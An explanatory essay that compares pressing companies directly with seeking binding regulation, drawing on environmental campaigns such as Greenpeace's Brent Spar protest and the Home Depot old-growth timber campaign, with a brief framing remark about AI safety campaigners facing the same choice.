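# Private politics versus public regulation in environmental campaigning, and what it implies for AI safety

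## What private politics and public regulation are

In private politics, activists try to change a company's conduct by pressing the company directly instead of going through government. Public regulation means binding rules that a state makes and enforces, including rules that campaigners win through the courts. Environmental groups have long used both, but from about 1990 they put much more of their effort into companies. With some of those companies, they created a large body of private rules for forests, fisheries, farms and factories. Scholars still disagree about whether this was a good use of their effort. The disagreement now matters to AI safety campaigners, who also have to choose between pressing legislators and pressing frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

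### The basic terms

David Baron, a political economist at Stanford, introduced the term private politics. In *Private Politics* (2001), Baron explains that the conflict is private because neither side relies on lawmaking or the courts to settle it, and that it is politics because people are trying to further their interests by imposing their will on others. An activist group usually has no seat on the board of the company it targets and no legal claim against it. Baron argues in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001) that the group's influence comes from the possibility that the public will support its cause.

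*Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) gives an example of private politics. In the summer of 2000, just before the Sydney Olympics, Greenpeace launched a boycott of Coca-Cola, an Olympic sponsor whose dispensing machines used hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Greenpeace published a poster of Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap and urged people to paste it on the machines, rather than lobbying the Australian government or the US Congress to outlaw the gases or asking an environmental agency for a new rule. Coca-Cola announced that it would stop using the gases in refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Olympics.

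The US Marine Mammal Protection Act is an example of public regulation. In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna swim with dolphins, and crews who net the two together to catch the tuna often kill the dolphins. According to a 1991 trade panel report in the archive of the World Trade Organization (WTO), US authorities licensed American boats to fish there on condition that the whole fleet's accidental toll stayed within 20,500 dolphins a year, and they could seize the cargo of a boat that broke the Act. Coca-Cola could refuse Greenpeace's demands and accept the consequences, but tuna captains were legally required to comply with the Act.

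In self-regulation, a firm or industry voluntarily limits its own conduct beyond what the law requires. The standard example is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. *The Private Regulation of Global Corporate Conduct* (Vogel 2006) reports that several national chemical associations adopted the programme partly to head off stricter plant-safety laws after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India.

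Private governance is wider, covering standing rules, monitoring and sanctions run by companies, campaign groups or both, often to govern other people's conduct. The Fair Labor Association, for instance, sends auditors into footwear brands' supplier factories to check whether they follow a code on working conditions. Bartley, in *Rules without Rights*, calls such arrangements "private regulation" and distinguishes them from self-regulation because the rules apply to someone else, usually a supplier. Vogel calls much the same thing "civil regulation".

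In certification, one tool of private governance, an independent auditor confirms that a producer meets a private standard. The producer may then show a label on its products, premises or literature (Meidinger, 2001, *Environmental Certification Programs and U.S. Environmental Law*). In 1990 the Rainforest Alliance, an American campaign group, certified the teak plantations of Java's state forestry company, Perum Perhutani, so that furniture makers could buy the teak as an alternative to timber from clear-cut forest. The Alliance could not fine the company or arrest anyone, but it could sanction it by suspending the certificates, and did so in 2001 after violent clashes between the company's armed guards and villagers.

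The people who call for a private rule, the people who write it and the people who have to follow it may be three separate groups. For example, a campaign in Germany can lead to a standard that binds a logger in Borneo who took no part in the campaign or in writing the standard. *Private Regulation in the Global Economy* (Büthe, 2010) treats the distinction between these groups as central to the subject.

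### How pressure on a company works

A campaign begins by picking a target. Baron advises activists to look for a company that sells to consumers, whose customers can easily switch to a rival, and which operates in many countries, so that its conduct in one place can bring protest in another. Such a company is usually brand-sensitive, meaning that it loses sales, staff or investors when its name is tied to a harm. A maker of machine tools is a poorer target. The issue matters as much as the firm, and it has to be simple, morally compelling and likely to interest journalists.

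Greenpeace's campaign against Shell in 1995 shows the remaining steps. Greenpeace demanded that Shell UK drop its plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil storage platform of about 14,500 tons, in the deep ocean. To put pressure on Shell, fourteen activists landed on the platform on April 30 with nine journalists, and German television covered the three-week occupation at length. Motorists in Germany boycotted Shell, whose sales there fell by 20 to 30 percent, and in some areas by 40. The mayor of Leipzig banned Shell fuel from city vehicles. In June Shell UK announced that it would not sink the platform and would try to dismantle it on land.

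Few campaigns go like this. Baron suspects that most boycotts fail and that people remember the ones that worked. Vogel finds that campaigns have seldom hurt their targets' sales or share prices, yet many of those firms gave way. Vogel's explanation is that companies with valuable brands are very averse to risk, and that some executives share their critics' concerns. Baron adds that many firms change their practices early to avoid becoming targets, much as the possibility of a presidential veto shapes bills that are never vetoed. This is plausible but hard to test, because the evidence would be campaigns that never took place.

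Baron (2012), in *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics*, distinguishes confrontation from cooperative private politics, in which activists work with a firm. For example, McDonald's and the group Environmental Defense set up a joint task force, which in 1991 identified 40 steps to cut the chain's solid waste by 80 percent. Other groups were already attacking McDonald's at the time, so the company was under pressure when it cooperated.

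Once a company has made a pledge, someone must monitor it. This was easy with the Brent Spar, because no one could have sunk a 14,500-ton platform unnoticed after so much television coverage. But most pledges concern things that happen out of sight, in a supplier's factory or forest. Bartley describes the case of Yue Yuen, the world's largest maker of athletic shoes, whose managers in south China at first gave the brands' auditors falsified records and coached workers on how to answer questions. Under continued scrutiny they did make reforms, such as replacing toxic glues. But in 2014, more than a decade into those reforms, over 40,000 workers went on strike after discovering that the company had not been paying the social insurance contributions required by Chinese law.

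Another weakness, which the Brent Spar also illustrates, is that a campaign against a company has to convince only the public and can win before the facts are established. Soon after Shell gave in to the boycott, an article in the journal *Nature* concluded that sinking the platform would probably have done minimal harm, and Greenpeace apologised for having estimated that there were 5,000 tons of oil sludge on board, where Shell had estimated about 100.

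### How the law route works

A campaign that works through the law needs someone with public authority to act. It can win a majority in a legislature, persuade an agency to use its existing rule-making powers, or go to court to make a government or a firm obey an existing law. Companies can lobby against it in each case. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, whom Baron quotes, said that smart environmentalists had stopped bothering with governments because lobbying "takes forever" and corporations can easily counter-lobby.

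If the campaign wins, officials need a rule they can measure and apply. The dolphin law shows how complicated this becomes. A limit on American boats alone would have let foreign fleets keep killing dolphins and selling tuna in the United States, so the Act also banned yellowfin tuna from any country whose fleet in the eastern tropical Pacific killed dolphins at more than 1.25 times the average American rate. To stop that tuna from arriving through third countries, it extended the ban to "intermediary nations" that kept buying it.

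Laws must then be enforced, and many fail at this stage. Vogel argues that the problem in developing countries is less a lack of regulations than governments that cannot or will not enforce the ones they have. Some governments fear that enforcement would drive away foreign investment. Rich countries also fail to enforce rules. Vogel cites a 2006 finding that two-thirds of the countries that had signed a convention against bribing foreign officials had done little or nothing to enforce it.

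A pledge covers only the company that gave it. It leaves out the laggard, a firm that does not join a voluntary commitment and may gain by staying out. A law has the advantage of covering laggards too, at least within the country's borders. To reach firms abroad, a government has to use trade measures, as the United States did with tuna, and that became much harder around 1990.

### Why campaigners turned to companies around 1990

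Activists were pressing companies long before the 1990s. In the early twentieth century the National Consumers' League in the United States had a "White Label" for garments made in clean and healthful conditions, and in the 1970s activists targeted firms that sold infant formula in poor countries or did business in apartheid South Africa. By Bartley's count, projects to improve conditions in global industries grew from only a handful in the mid-1990s to dozens a decade later. In 2006 Vogel put the number of industry and product codes at more than 250.

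Trade law was part of the reason. Mexico challenged the American tuna ban under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that preceded the WTO, and in 1991 a panel found the ban contrary to the agreement. The panel reasoned that the ban concerned how crews caught the fish, which made no difference to tuna as a product. The United States therefore had to treat Mexican tuna no worse than its own, however many dolphins the Mexican boats killed. The panel accepted the "Dolphin Safe" label because tuna could be sold with or without it, and any advantage it gave depended on consumers' free choice. The label was not wholly private, since an American statute fixed which tuna could carry it, but campaigners could still conclude that an appeal to shoppers was legally safer than a ban at the border.

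The panel recommended international negotiation instead. Governments tried that for forests the following year and achieved very little. Environmental groups had pushed for a binding forest convention at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, but governments adopted the United Nations' *Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles for a Global Consensus* (1992). It affirms that states have a "sovereign and inalienable right" to use their forests, including by converting them to other uses under their development plans, and it calls on them to avoid unilateral timber bans that conflict with international agreements. The International Tropical Timber Organization turned down a request from campaign groups for a certification and labelling system. Vogel says this was largely because developing countries opposed it.

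*Certified Globalization* (Bartley 2004) describes how Austria's parliament passed a law in 1992 restricting imports of tropical timber unless the forests met certain management conditions. Faced with a challenge under GATT, the government rescinded the law and gave roughly $1.2 million to the Forest Stewardship Council, the private certification scheme that campaigners and companies were then setting up. The trade rules bind only governments, so they did not apply to private labels. Vogel calls this a major "loophole" in trade law that European governments and campaign groups chose to exploit.

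Trade law is only part of the explanation. Bartley notes that the rules never banned all import restrictions, and Vogel notes that few Western governments were willing to make trade depend on their partners' environmental or labour standards. Governments also helped bring about private regulation. *Certifying Forests and Factories* (Bartley 2003) traces private certification to campaigns against companies combined with a neo-liberal political setting, which governments helped to create. The Clinton administration in the United States and the Blair government in Britain, which then preferred voluntary programmes to new regulation, brought companies, unions and campaign groups together to write labour codes.

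Companies had meanwhile become better targets. Bartley cites an estimate that intangible assets such as brand image rose from about 17 percent of corporations' market value in 1975 to about 80 percent in 2005. Big retailers took a growing share of sales, and many famous brands stopped making their own products and bought from independent suppliers around the world, whose prices and materials they could largely dictate. Activists could point out that a company able to specify the stitching on a shoe could also specify the conditions in the factory, and they could hope to reach thousands of producers by pressuring a few buyers. Jason Clay of the conservation group WWF claimed in 2010 that 300 to 500 companies controlled at least 70 percent of the trade in the 15 most significant commodities, and that if those companies changed, the rest would follow automatically.

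### Three views of where to press

Some would press companies first. In *Beyond Politics*, a 2017 book on climate change, Vandenbergh and Gilligan argue that private action can cut emissions now and buy time while governments move slowly or resist. Others would press governments first. They can point to Bartley's study of forests and factories in Indonesia and China, which finds that private rules have mostly failed to bring about sustainability or fairness, largely because no global standard can bypass local politics. A third group would press companies to help get laws passed. As Vogel observes, a firm that has accepted a costlier standard wants its rivals to bear the same cost, so campaigners may be able to win its support for a statute.

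Hardly anyone holds one of these views to the exclusion of the others. Farber (2018), in *Going Private*, a review of *Beyond Politics*, credits even Vandenbergh and Gilligan with the point that it is a mistake to rely on a single strategy. Vogel thinks civil regulation has achieved something but cannot replace effective government, and that its future depends on whether its standards acquire legal status. But campaign groups have limited money and staff, and pressure on companies may help or hinder the pursuit of law, so the order matters. The three views part on six points:

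- Whether private rules change what producers do, or mostly reward those who already met the standard. To tell, one needs the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule or campaign.
- Who deserves the credit for the fall in Brazil's deforestation between 2004 and 2012, the state that enforced its forest laws or the companies that made commitments.
- How much leakage there is. Leakage is harm that moves to places, firms or markets outside a rule's reach and so cancels part of the rule's effect.
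- What private rules do to the demand for law. They may weaken it, which is called crowding out, as the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* suggest, or law and private rules may strengthen each other, which is called complementarity. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, find in a formal model that even who gains from private politics, activists or firms, depends on whether a regulator is active.
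- Which lasts longer, a pledge that a company can drop when attention moves on, or a law that a later government can repeal or stop enforcing.
- Whether rules that campaigners and companies agree between themselves have legitimacy, that is, whether the people bound by them have reason to accept them. Bartley worried in 2004 that governments would end up merely supplementing private rules, when they ought to be placing industry under democratic control.

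## The case for pressing companies first: the old-growth timber campaigns

People who would press companies first usually begin by pointing to legislative inaction. *Reconceptualizing the Future of Environmental Law* (Vandenbergh 2015) notes that Congress passed the main American pollution statutes between 1970 and 1990 and no major one in the 25 years since. A carbon price would need sixty votes in the Senate, and a climate treaty sixty-seven. By Vandenbergh's figures, every decade of delay locks in almost one degree Fahrenheit of warming and adds 40 percent to the cost. Vandenbergh and the physicist Jonathan Gilligan, who wrote *Beyond Politics* together, think companies and households could meanwhile cut emissions by an average of a billion tons a year between 2016 and 2025.

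They also argue that big buyers can reach places that laws cannot. *The New Wal-Mart Effect* (Vandenbergh 2007) found that more than half of the largest firms in eight retail and industrial sectors put environmental requirements on their suppliers. Because these requirements are terms in purchase contracts, they can bind a sawmill in a country with lax laws, and the kind of trade rules that defeated the American tuna ban don't apply to them. According to Vandenbergh's *Private Environmental Governance*, some companies report that supply contracts limit their use of toxic substances more than the federal toxics statute does.

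Farber lists the reasons *Beyond Politics* gives for why companies act: pressure from investors and from large customers such as Walmart, savings from using less energy, and above all brand reputation. Several of these would influence companies without any campaign. Campaign groups claim that a company will act sooner and do more if someone campaigns against it.

Rainforest Action Network (RAN), a campaign group in San Francisco, came to this view after winning some fights with loggers. *Felling the Lumbering Giants* (Krill 2001) describes how RAN had campaigned at what it called the point of destruction, against particular loggers in particular forests. RAN helped save California's Headwaters redwoods, but cedar from British Columbia replaced them on the market. When it helped save Clayoquot Sound in British Columbia, the logging company moved further north. American rules such as the Northwest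 Forest Plan of 1994, which restricted logging in federal forests, did not apply in Canada. By 1997 RAN had concluded that it had to reduce demand. Wood from British Columbia and the Amazon ended up in the same home-improvement stores, which were in cities, where campaigners could find volunteers.

### The Home Depot campaign

Home Depot, the world's largest home-improvement chain, had about 10 percent of the American lumber market and had made promises about its wood before. In *Fueling the chain saws*, its case against the company, the Rainforest Action Network (RAN) quotes a 1992 statement that Home Depot had begun "a de facto phaseout" of products not proven to come from sustainable forestry. In May 1997 the company promised to stop buying old-growth redwood and told its supplier Louisiana Pacific to send only lumber from second- and third-growth forests, according to RAN's *The Home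 Depot Decides Not to Sell Old-Growth Redwood*. But in 1998 its stores still sold old-growth cedar and Douglas fir from North America, mahogany from the Amazon, and lauan and ramin from Southeast Asia. The company replied that it had 5,000 suppliers and over 50,000 products and that change "doesn't happen overnight".

RAN, Greenpeace, the American Lands Alliance and other groups took the dispute to Home Depot's stores. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a catalogue of protest campaigns at Swarthmore College, the nationwide campaign began on October 14, 1998, with demonstrations at 75 of the chain's 713 stores. Three protesters in New York locked themselves to the merchandise. In Rohnert Park, north of San Francisco, police arrested four people who were giving customers "rain forest tours" of the aisles and announcing over the intercom where to find the old-growth wood. Activists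 also hung a banner at the company's Atlanta headquarters reading "Home Depot: Stop Selling Old Growth", which Krill dates to August 1998 and the database dates to late October. On St. Patrick's Day 1999, activists protested at more than 150 stores.

In May 1999 an activist in a bear costume attached himself to the rafters above the cash register of a Toronto store next to Home Depot's Canadian head office and stayed there for several hours with a bullhorn. Annette Verschuren, who ran the Canadian business, later told RAN that she had ignored the protests until "you guys put that monkey in my store".

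Campaigners also fought Home Depot's plans for new stores at city council meetings, and some towns refused it zoning permits. This opposition probably mattered more than the banners, because the company expected to nearly double its number of stores, to over 1,300, by the end of 2001. It was also the only part of the campaign that went through government, although the councils were ruling on land use and had no say over forests.

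At Home Depot's annual meeting in late May, investors voted on a resolution asking the company to phase out old-growth wood. Two shareholders, Trillium Asset Management and the As You Sow Foundation, had filed it. They wrote to about 4,000 of the largest shareholders and telephoned 150 institutions, according to E Magazine's *Making Change, One Share at a Time*. The resolution won only 11.8 percent of the shares voted. But security guards shoved RAN's Michael Brune away from the microphone and kept members of the Nuxalk, an indigenous people of British Columbia, out of the room, which led to a bad headline for the company in the *Wall Street Journal*. Arthur Blank, the chief executive, said at the meeting that settling the old-growth issue was one of the company's top three priorities.

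On August 26, 1999, Blank announced that by the end of 2002 Home Depot would "eliminate from our stores wood from endangered areas" and give preference to certified wood. Rainforest Relief, one of the groups involved, said that another day of protest was only days away.

Participants disagree about why Home Depot changed its policy. Brune called the shareholder resolution "the final straw", while Blank insisted that the company was not responding to "any extreme group". Both had reasons to say so. But the sequence of promises supports the campaigners' account. Before the protests, the company had made only a broad statement with no deadline and a narrow promise about redwood, and after them it made a broad promise with a date.

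Shell gave in over the Brent Spar only after motorists boycotted the company. Home Depot seems to have acted because it feared a consumer backlash, before one had happened. Its promise was also much harder to check than Shell's because it covered tens of thousands of products, many containing wood that no customer could identify.

### From "old growth" to "endangered"

The protesters had asked Home Depot to stop selling old-growth wood. The American Lands Alliance used "old growth" to mean forest that no one has ever logged commercially, which is a fact that can usually be established. Blank instead promised to stop selling wood from "endangered" or "environmentally sensitive" areas. The Alliance noticed the change at once, and its victory notice, *Home Depot announces commitment to stop selling old-growth wood*, describes old-growth wood as "wood from endangered areas, as Home Depot prefers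 to say". Whether a forest is endangered is a matter of judgement, and Blank had not said who would decide.

The rest of the wording was loose too. Batyki, in *A Guide to Define Endangered Forests in BC*, observes that Home Depot had not promised to drop "all" wood from endangered areas or said that "certified" meant certified by the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), the scheme that campaigners trusted. Norman (1999), a campaigner against big chain stores, was sceptical within days, and in *Home Depot's Old Promises/Old Growth* likened the pledge to the redwood promise of 1997. Norman quoted a Californian timber dealer who said that certification dealt with how a forest was managed, not with the age of the trees. Only about 1 percent of the lumber sold worldwide was certified. Home Depot reportedly had one certified redwood producer, which could meet 3 percent of its needs.

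Krill worried in early 2001 that retailers would define "endangered" to leave out their main sources of timber. Two retailers, Wickes and Lanoga, were already claiming that the Great Bear Rainforest in British Columbia was not endangered.

So the campaign groups set about writing the definition themselves, well after the companies had signed up to it. The Wye Group's *Endangered Forests* (2002) came out in April 2002, eight months before Home Depot's deadline. By then over 400 companies had made similar commitments. They understood that they should buy more certified wood, but were "very unclear about what products they should phase out". The group proposed to count as endangered:

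- what is left undeveloped of naturally rare forests, such as tropical cloud forests
- the remnants of forests that people have made rare by converting at least 70 percent of them
- large intact forests without adequate protection
- the best surviving patches elsewhere
- forests where loggers break the law or violate human and indigenous rights.

Even this document left the minimum size of an "intact" forest to local consensus, and it ranged from 5,000 hectares in Chile to 50,000 in Russia. Industry representatives had come only to the early meetings, and the document was not the official position of any of the organisations whose members drafted it.

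Home Depot meanwhile set its own rules for which wood to refuse. It rejected uncertified wood from the ten forest regions that WWF considered most vulnerable. It also rejected 40 tree species that the World Conservation Monitoring Center listed as potentially endangered, unless the supplier had a legal export permit. These rules were usable and had outside science behind them, but they were much narrower than what the protesters in its stores had been asking for.

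### The retailers that followed

RAN correctly expected that one very large buyer would bring the others along. Activists contacted Home Depot's ten largest competitors straight after the announcement. Lowe's, the second-largest chain, wrote to RAN within two months to promise a stronger and faster policy, before anyone had demonstrated against it. HomeBase, Menards, Wickes, Lanoga, Payless Cashways and 84 Lumber also made commitments. 84 Lumber announced its phase-out, with a deadline at the end of 2003, two days before RAN was due to protest at its stores, according to Trellis' *84 Lumber Co. to Phase Out Endangered Wood*. Centex and Kaufman & Broad, the two largest home builders, gave in a week before the demonstrations planned against them. By Krill's count, the companies that had made commitments by early 2001 accounted for over 20 percent of wood sales in the United States.

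These dates bear out fairly well Baron's claim that many firms change early to avoid becoming targets.

The pledges differed. The policy that Lowe's (2000) published in August banned wood from the Great Bear Rainforest immediately and named the FSC as the company's preferred certifier, neither of which Blank had done. For other endangered forests, however, it promised a phase-out "as these areas are identified and mapped", and the maps did not yet exist. Centex and 84 Lumber treated the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), the American timber industry's own scheme, as equal to the FSC. Campaigners regarded SFI as worthless, because the trade association's members set its standards and automatically counted as meeting them.

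### How often boycotts succeed, and against whom

At least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some sort of concession, according to estimates by Monroe Friedman (1985, 1999) and King (2008) cited in King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011). King's data cover 133 boycotts of 177 firms between 1990 and 2005, according to the Kellogg School of Management, where King teaches.

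The data cover only "prominent" boycotts, meaning those that at least one of five national newspapers reported. Media attention also helps make firms concede, as King found in the 2008 study, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*. The success rate among all boycotts is therefore probably well below a quarter, which fits Baron's suspicion that most of them fail. Some concessions are also small, and much easier to make than finding out where the wood in a broom handle grew. In one of King's examples, Toyota in 2001 pulled an advertisement that Jesse Jackson had accused of racial stereotyping and promised to spend more with minority businesses.

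The Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* reports that King, like Vogel, finds that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue. Boycotts threaten a firm's reputation instead, and they work best against firms whose sales or reputation have recently declined. In King's data, share prices fell by an average of half a percent when activists announced a boycott. Findings from other studies are less consistent, and one study that Baron cites found that the market value of 54 targets rose.

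This helps explain how campaigners choose their targets. In King's 2011 analysis, the initial fall in a company's share price depended more on the characteristics of the company than on those of the campaign, and large firms were more vulnerable. A good reputation protected a firm from that initial fall but drew more press coverage afterwards. Public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements also brought coverage but had no effect on share prices. RAN used both in its Home Depot campaign, whose supporters included the band R.E.M. and the director Oliver Stone. Home Depot was a good target partly because it advertised its concern for the environment. Greenpeace made similar use of BP's green advertising, which one Greenpeace campaigner said gave the group the "impetus" to hold BP to its implicit promises.

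A company with a good record is harder to pressure. In 1982 Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a boycott, demanding that it give black-owned firms a share of its business in line with its sales to black customers. Beer drinkers can switch brands as easily as motorists can, but the company could point to its minority hiring and its good relations with black leaders in St. Louis, and the campaign ended without the agreement Jackson wanted.

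The company most vulnerable to pressure may not be the one doing the most damage. Krill named Boise Cascade as the largest logger of old growth in the United States and the largest distributor of old-growth wood from the Great Bear Rainforest. By early 2001 it still had not changed its practices, long after retailers had changed theirs. Pressure on retailers could affect it only through its customers.

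There is also some reason to distrust what companies announce under pressure. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) studied 221 boycotts and found that the targeted firms significantly increased their public claims of good conduct, which it interprets as a way of diluting bad press. A purchasing policy might be such a claim, so the better test of the timber campaigns is whether less old-growth forest was logged.

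### What changed in the forests

Some of the changes were real. Trillium Asset Management's *Home Depot's Endangered Forest Policy* (2004) credits Home Depot with brokering six months of talks between Chilean logging companies and American environmental groups. The Chilean companies agreed to stop logging native forests and to have their plantations certified by the FSC. Pressure from Home Depot and other buyers also contributed to the agreement over the Great Bear Rainforest. Home Depot cut its purchases from Indonesia by more than 85 percent, though this reduces logging only if other buyers don't take the wood. Trillium had co-filed the 1999 resolution and so had reason to see a success, but it acknowledged that there was too little FSC wood to buy and that few customers asked for it.

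Home Depot had not finished phasing out old-growth wood by the 2002 deadline. In 2003, more than 70 percent of its products were free of old-growth wood, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database.

In September 1999 Norman reported that Mendocino Redwood, Home Depot's main redwood supplier, had just failed to gain certification. National Wildlife Federation's *Bay Area Home Depot Stores Stock Up on Sustainable Wood* (2011) reports that the company had since gained FSC certification and was leaving every tree more than 200 years old standing. It also reports that Home Depot was selling only FSC framing lumber in a group of San Francisco Bay Area stores, at no extra charge. Logging on that land clearly changed, but without a comparable redwood forest whose buyers had promised nothing, it is harder to say how much of the change Home Depot caused.

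The figures for the whole company are less impressive. Home Depot's *Sustainable Forestry Report* (2024) gives the results of a supplier survey for the 2022 financial year. The company sold 4.2 percent of its wood as FSC certified, more than two decades after promising to prefer certified wood. A larger share, 12.3 percent, grew in FSC-certified forests, but much of it was sold without the label. The figure the company features most prominently is 61.6 percent, which counts every third-party scheme, including SFI. About 17 percent of its wood came from Canada, where the company relies on its suppliers and on public regulation to ensure that logging is sustainable.

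The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that had joined the original campaign, concluded that the loose wording of Home Depot's 1999 promise had done lasting harm. NRDC's *Home Depot*, from 2022, points out that the company's policy still rested on a promise to avoid "endangered regions" that it had never defined. Home Depot said on its website that there was "limited scientific consensus" on how to identify them. NRDC argued that the policy did not stop the company from buying wood from never-logged forest in northern Canada. By then, Lowe's had set a target of 100 percent certified or controlled wood by 2025, which NRDC thought was better than Home Depot's policy but still inadequate.

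Investors then backed the kind of resolution they had refused to back in 1999. On May 19, 2022, 64.7 percent of the votes cast at Home Depot's annual meeting supported a resolution from the fund manager Green Century, according to IR Impact's *Home Depot shareholders back deforestation and racial equity proposals* (2022). The resolution asked the company to report on whether and how it could do more to eliminate deforestation and the degradation of primary forests in its supply chains. NRDC's *Home Depot Investors Call for Major Forest Policy Renovation* recounts that the board had opposed it.

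Since 2018 Home Depot had accepted wood from the Amazon and Congo basins, Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands only with FSC certification. The company responded in the 2024 report by promising that, by the end of its 2026 financial year, its main wood-buying departments would accept wood from ten more regions only if it was certified or plantation-grown. These regions include Borneo and Sumatra, the Greater Mekong and the Brazilian savanna. Because the rules name specific places, outsiders can check them in a way they never could with "endangered areas". None of the places is in North America, which supplies nearly 80 percent of the company's wood.

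Green Century's *Home Depot Issues New Sustainable Forestry Report* (2024) welcomed the tropical rules and called the Canadian policy inadequate. NRDC's *On Forests, Home Depot Fails to Meet the Moment* called the response greenwashing because it ignored degradation, the damage that logging does to a forest without permanently removing it. Investors have not pushed as hard since. A broader proposal, that Home Depot assess its effects on nature from paints and herbicides as well as lumber, won 17 percent of the vote in May 2025, according to Green Century's *Shareholders ask Home Depot to do more to protect nature* (2025). A similar proposal won 14.3 percent a year later, according to Green Century's *Investors ask Home Depot to disclose its impact on nature* (2026).

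## The case for pressing governments first

More than twenty years after promising to avoid "endangered" forests, Home Depot had still not defined which forests those were. People who would press governments first think campaigners should have expected this. In their view, competition punishes a firm that takes on costs its rivals avoid, so firms volunteer only small, cheap changes. They also argue that only a law can bind the firms that lag behind, that only a state can inspect every firm and punish those that cheat, and that campaigns against companies take time away from politics.

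Most of this argument comes from David Vogel, Tim Bartley and Robert Reich, who was labour secretary under President Clinton. Vogel judges companies the most generously, and Reich the least.

### Why a firm won't pay alone

Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should not take on social responsibilities. In *Supercapitalism*, Reich (2007) argues that in many cases they cannot. Container ships, satellite links and later the internet made it easy for shoppers and investors to switch to a better deal, so a company that spends money on good conduct risks losing them. It can still afford public relations and measures that pay for themselves, but Reich regards the latter as just good business practice.

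Reich doesn't blame companies. He argues that people want low prices as shoppers but stable jobs and a stable climate as citizens, and that only politics lets them choose between the two. Laws that banned child labour and set a forty-hour week raised prices, and voters accepted that. Everyone paid those higher prices, but a shopper who pays more for responsibly logged wood has no assurance that others will do the same.

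The weak point in Reich's argument is that a campaign can change what is profitable. If the threat of protests makes old-growth cedar bad for business, a retailer will stop buying it, whether or not anyone calls that corporate responsibility.

Vogel's *The Market for Virtue* (2006) makes a more modest, more defensible claim. Vogel accepts that pressure on companies has improved some labour, human rights and environmental practices in developing countries, but thinks it can't do much more without more effective government regulation. The clothing trade fits this view. Bartley describes orders for clothes and shoes moving back and forth between China and Indonesia as wages and labour unrest rose and fell. A factory owner in either country who raises wages when competitors don't can expect to lose orders. The leading brands' labour programmes have brought some improvement, but perhaps only where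 close relationships with suppliers could replace fierce competition.

### How many firms stay outside

Bartley considers forest certification perhaps the most influential private regulation, but most of the world's forests are still outside it. In 2001, eight years after its founding, the FSC had certified 22 million hectares, roughly 1 percent of the forest land open to production. By 2012 it had reached about 7.5 percent. SA8000, a private standard for factory working conditions, covered over 2 million workers by 2014, at most 1 percent of the workforce in global supply chains.

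These figures somewhat understate what the private schemes achieved. The FSC's industry-backed rivals had certified about another 11 percent by 2012, and competition with the FSC had made their rules stricter. But about four-fifths of the eligible forest still had neither kind of certificate.

The obvious objection is that a law binds laggards only if it passes. Vandenbergh's count of the Senate votes needed for a carbon price supports this objection, as does the failure of the forest convention in 1992. Reich's own figures make the problem look worse. Washington had 7,000 lobbyists in 1975, 35,000 in 1993 and close to 60,000 by 2007. Reich says most of them are fighting other companies' lobbyists, but they make so much noise that citizens can't be heard.

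Reich proposes cleaning up politics first, for example by sending all campaign donations through blind trusts so that candidates never learn who gave what. That is a large undertaking for a campaigner trying to protect a particular forest.

But gridlock also protects existing laws. Congress passed strong environmental statutes in the 1970s, and a campaign that can use one of them doesn't have to find sixty Senate votes for a new law.

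### Inspectors and whom they serve

Bartley's case for the state rests on what happens in factories and forests after a company in a rich country adopts a rule. Between 2007 and 2014, Bartley conducted 145 interviews about labour and forestry standards in Indonesia and China, and analysed audit reports and factory surveys. Bartley argues against the "hope of transcendence", the book's term for the idea that a demanding buyer can bring a factory or forest up to the best global practice regardless of local politics.

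Bartley found little sign of this for labour. He compared workers in certified and uncertified Chinese garment factories, controlling for differences between the workers and between the factories, and found no differences in reported wages, timely payment, verbal abuse or knowledge of labour law, according to a book review in *LSE Review of Books*.

Forest certification did better. Bartley (2018), in *Was Karl Polanyi wrong?*, concedes that the FSC's standards stayed relatively stringent on logging, ecosystems and land rights. Labour was again the exception. Auditors rarely even noted that Chinese law restricted timber workers' right to organise, or that Indonesian employers routinely violated that right.

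The Indonesian evidence also counts against relying on law. In both certified and uncertified factories, 30 percent of workers were in non-permanent jobs of a kind that Indonesian law expressly prohibited, so the law had failed as badly as certification. Bartley shows convincingly that private rules can't get round a weak or hostile state, but that doesn't mean a campaigner in London or San Francisco can do much to improve that state. Such states can improve, as Brazil's did when it began to enforce its forest laws, but the Brazilian government itself had to decide to enforce them.

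Rich countries have a different problem, regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Reich, who favours regulation, says that most regulations exist because some business wanted them. Daubanes and Rochet (2013), in *Activists versus Captured Regulators*, set out a simple model of what capture costs. Suppose that dismantling an oil platform costs the firm *c* and is worth *v* to everyone else. A legislature that cares about everyone equally wants the work done whenever *v* is at least *c*. But it has to leave the decision to an agency with more expertise, and the agency gives the firm's profits extra weight, α. The agency therefore orders the work only when

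*v* ≥ (1 + α)*c*

If α is 0.5, the agency will order a $10 million clean-up only if it is worth at least $15 million. If the same clean-up is worth $12 million, it never happens, although it should because it is worth more than it costs.

Daubanes and Rochet then add activists who can threaten a boycott. If the agency expects a boycott to make the firm give in anyway, it will order the work at the start and spare everyone the fight. The threat makes a captured agency behave as if it were less biased. This is a good reason to keep pressing companies even where a regulator exists.

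However, it works only if the activists are right. Greenpeace was wrong about how much oil was in the Brent Spar, and the British government had approved Shell's plan for it. The model also assumes that the legislature is honest, which Reich doubts.

### Where campaigners' effort goes

Reich's most contentious claim is that campaigns for corporate responsibility do harm. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Supercapitalism*, he calls the movement distracting and even counterproductive. The reasoning is that people who believe companies can be shamed into good behaviour stop demanding laws.

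That may be true of some people, but Reich's talk includes no measurement of how the public responds. Bartley notes that few reformers have given up entirely on governments. Many took up company campaigns as a second choice when they saw no chance of a law. Some campaigners also cannot switch easily between pressing companies and pressing governments. The volunteers who gave "rain forest tours" of Home Depot, for example, could not have drafted a legal complaint instead.

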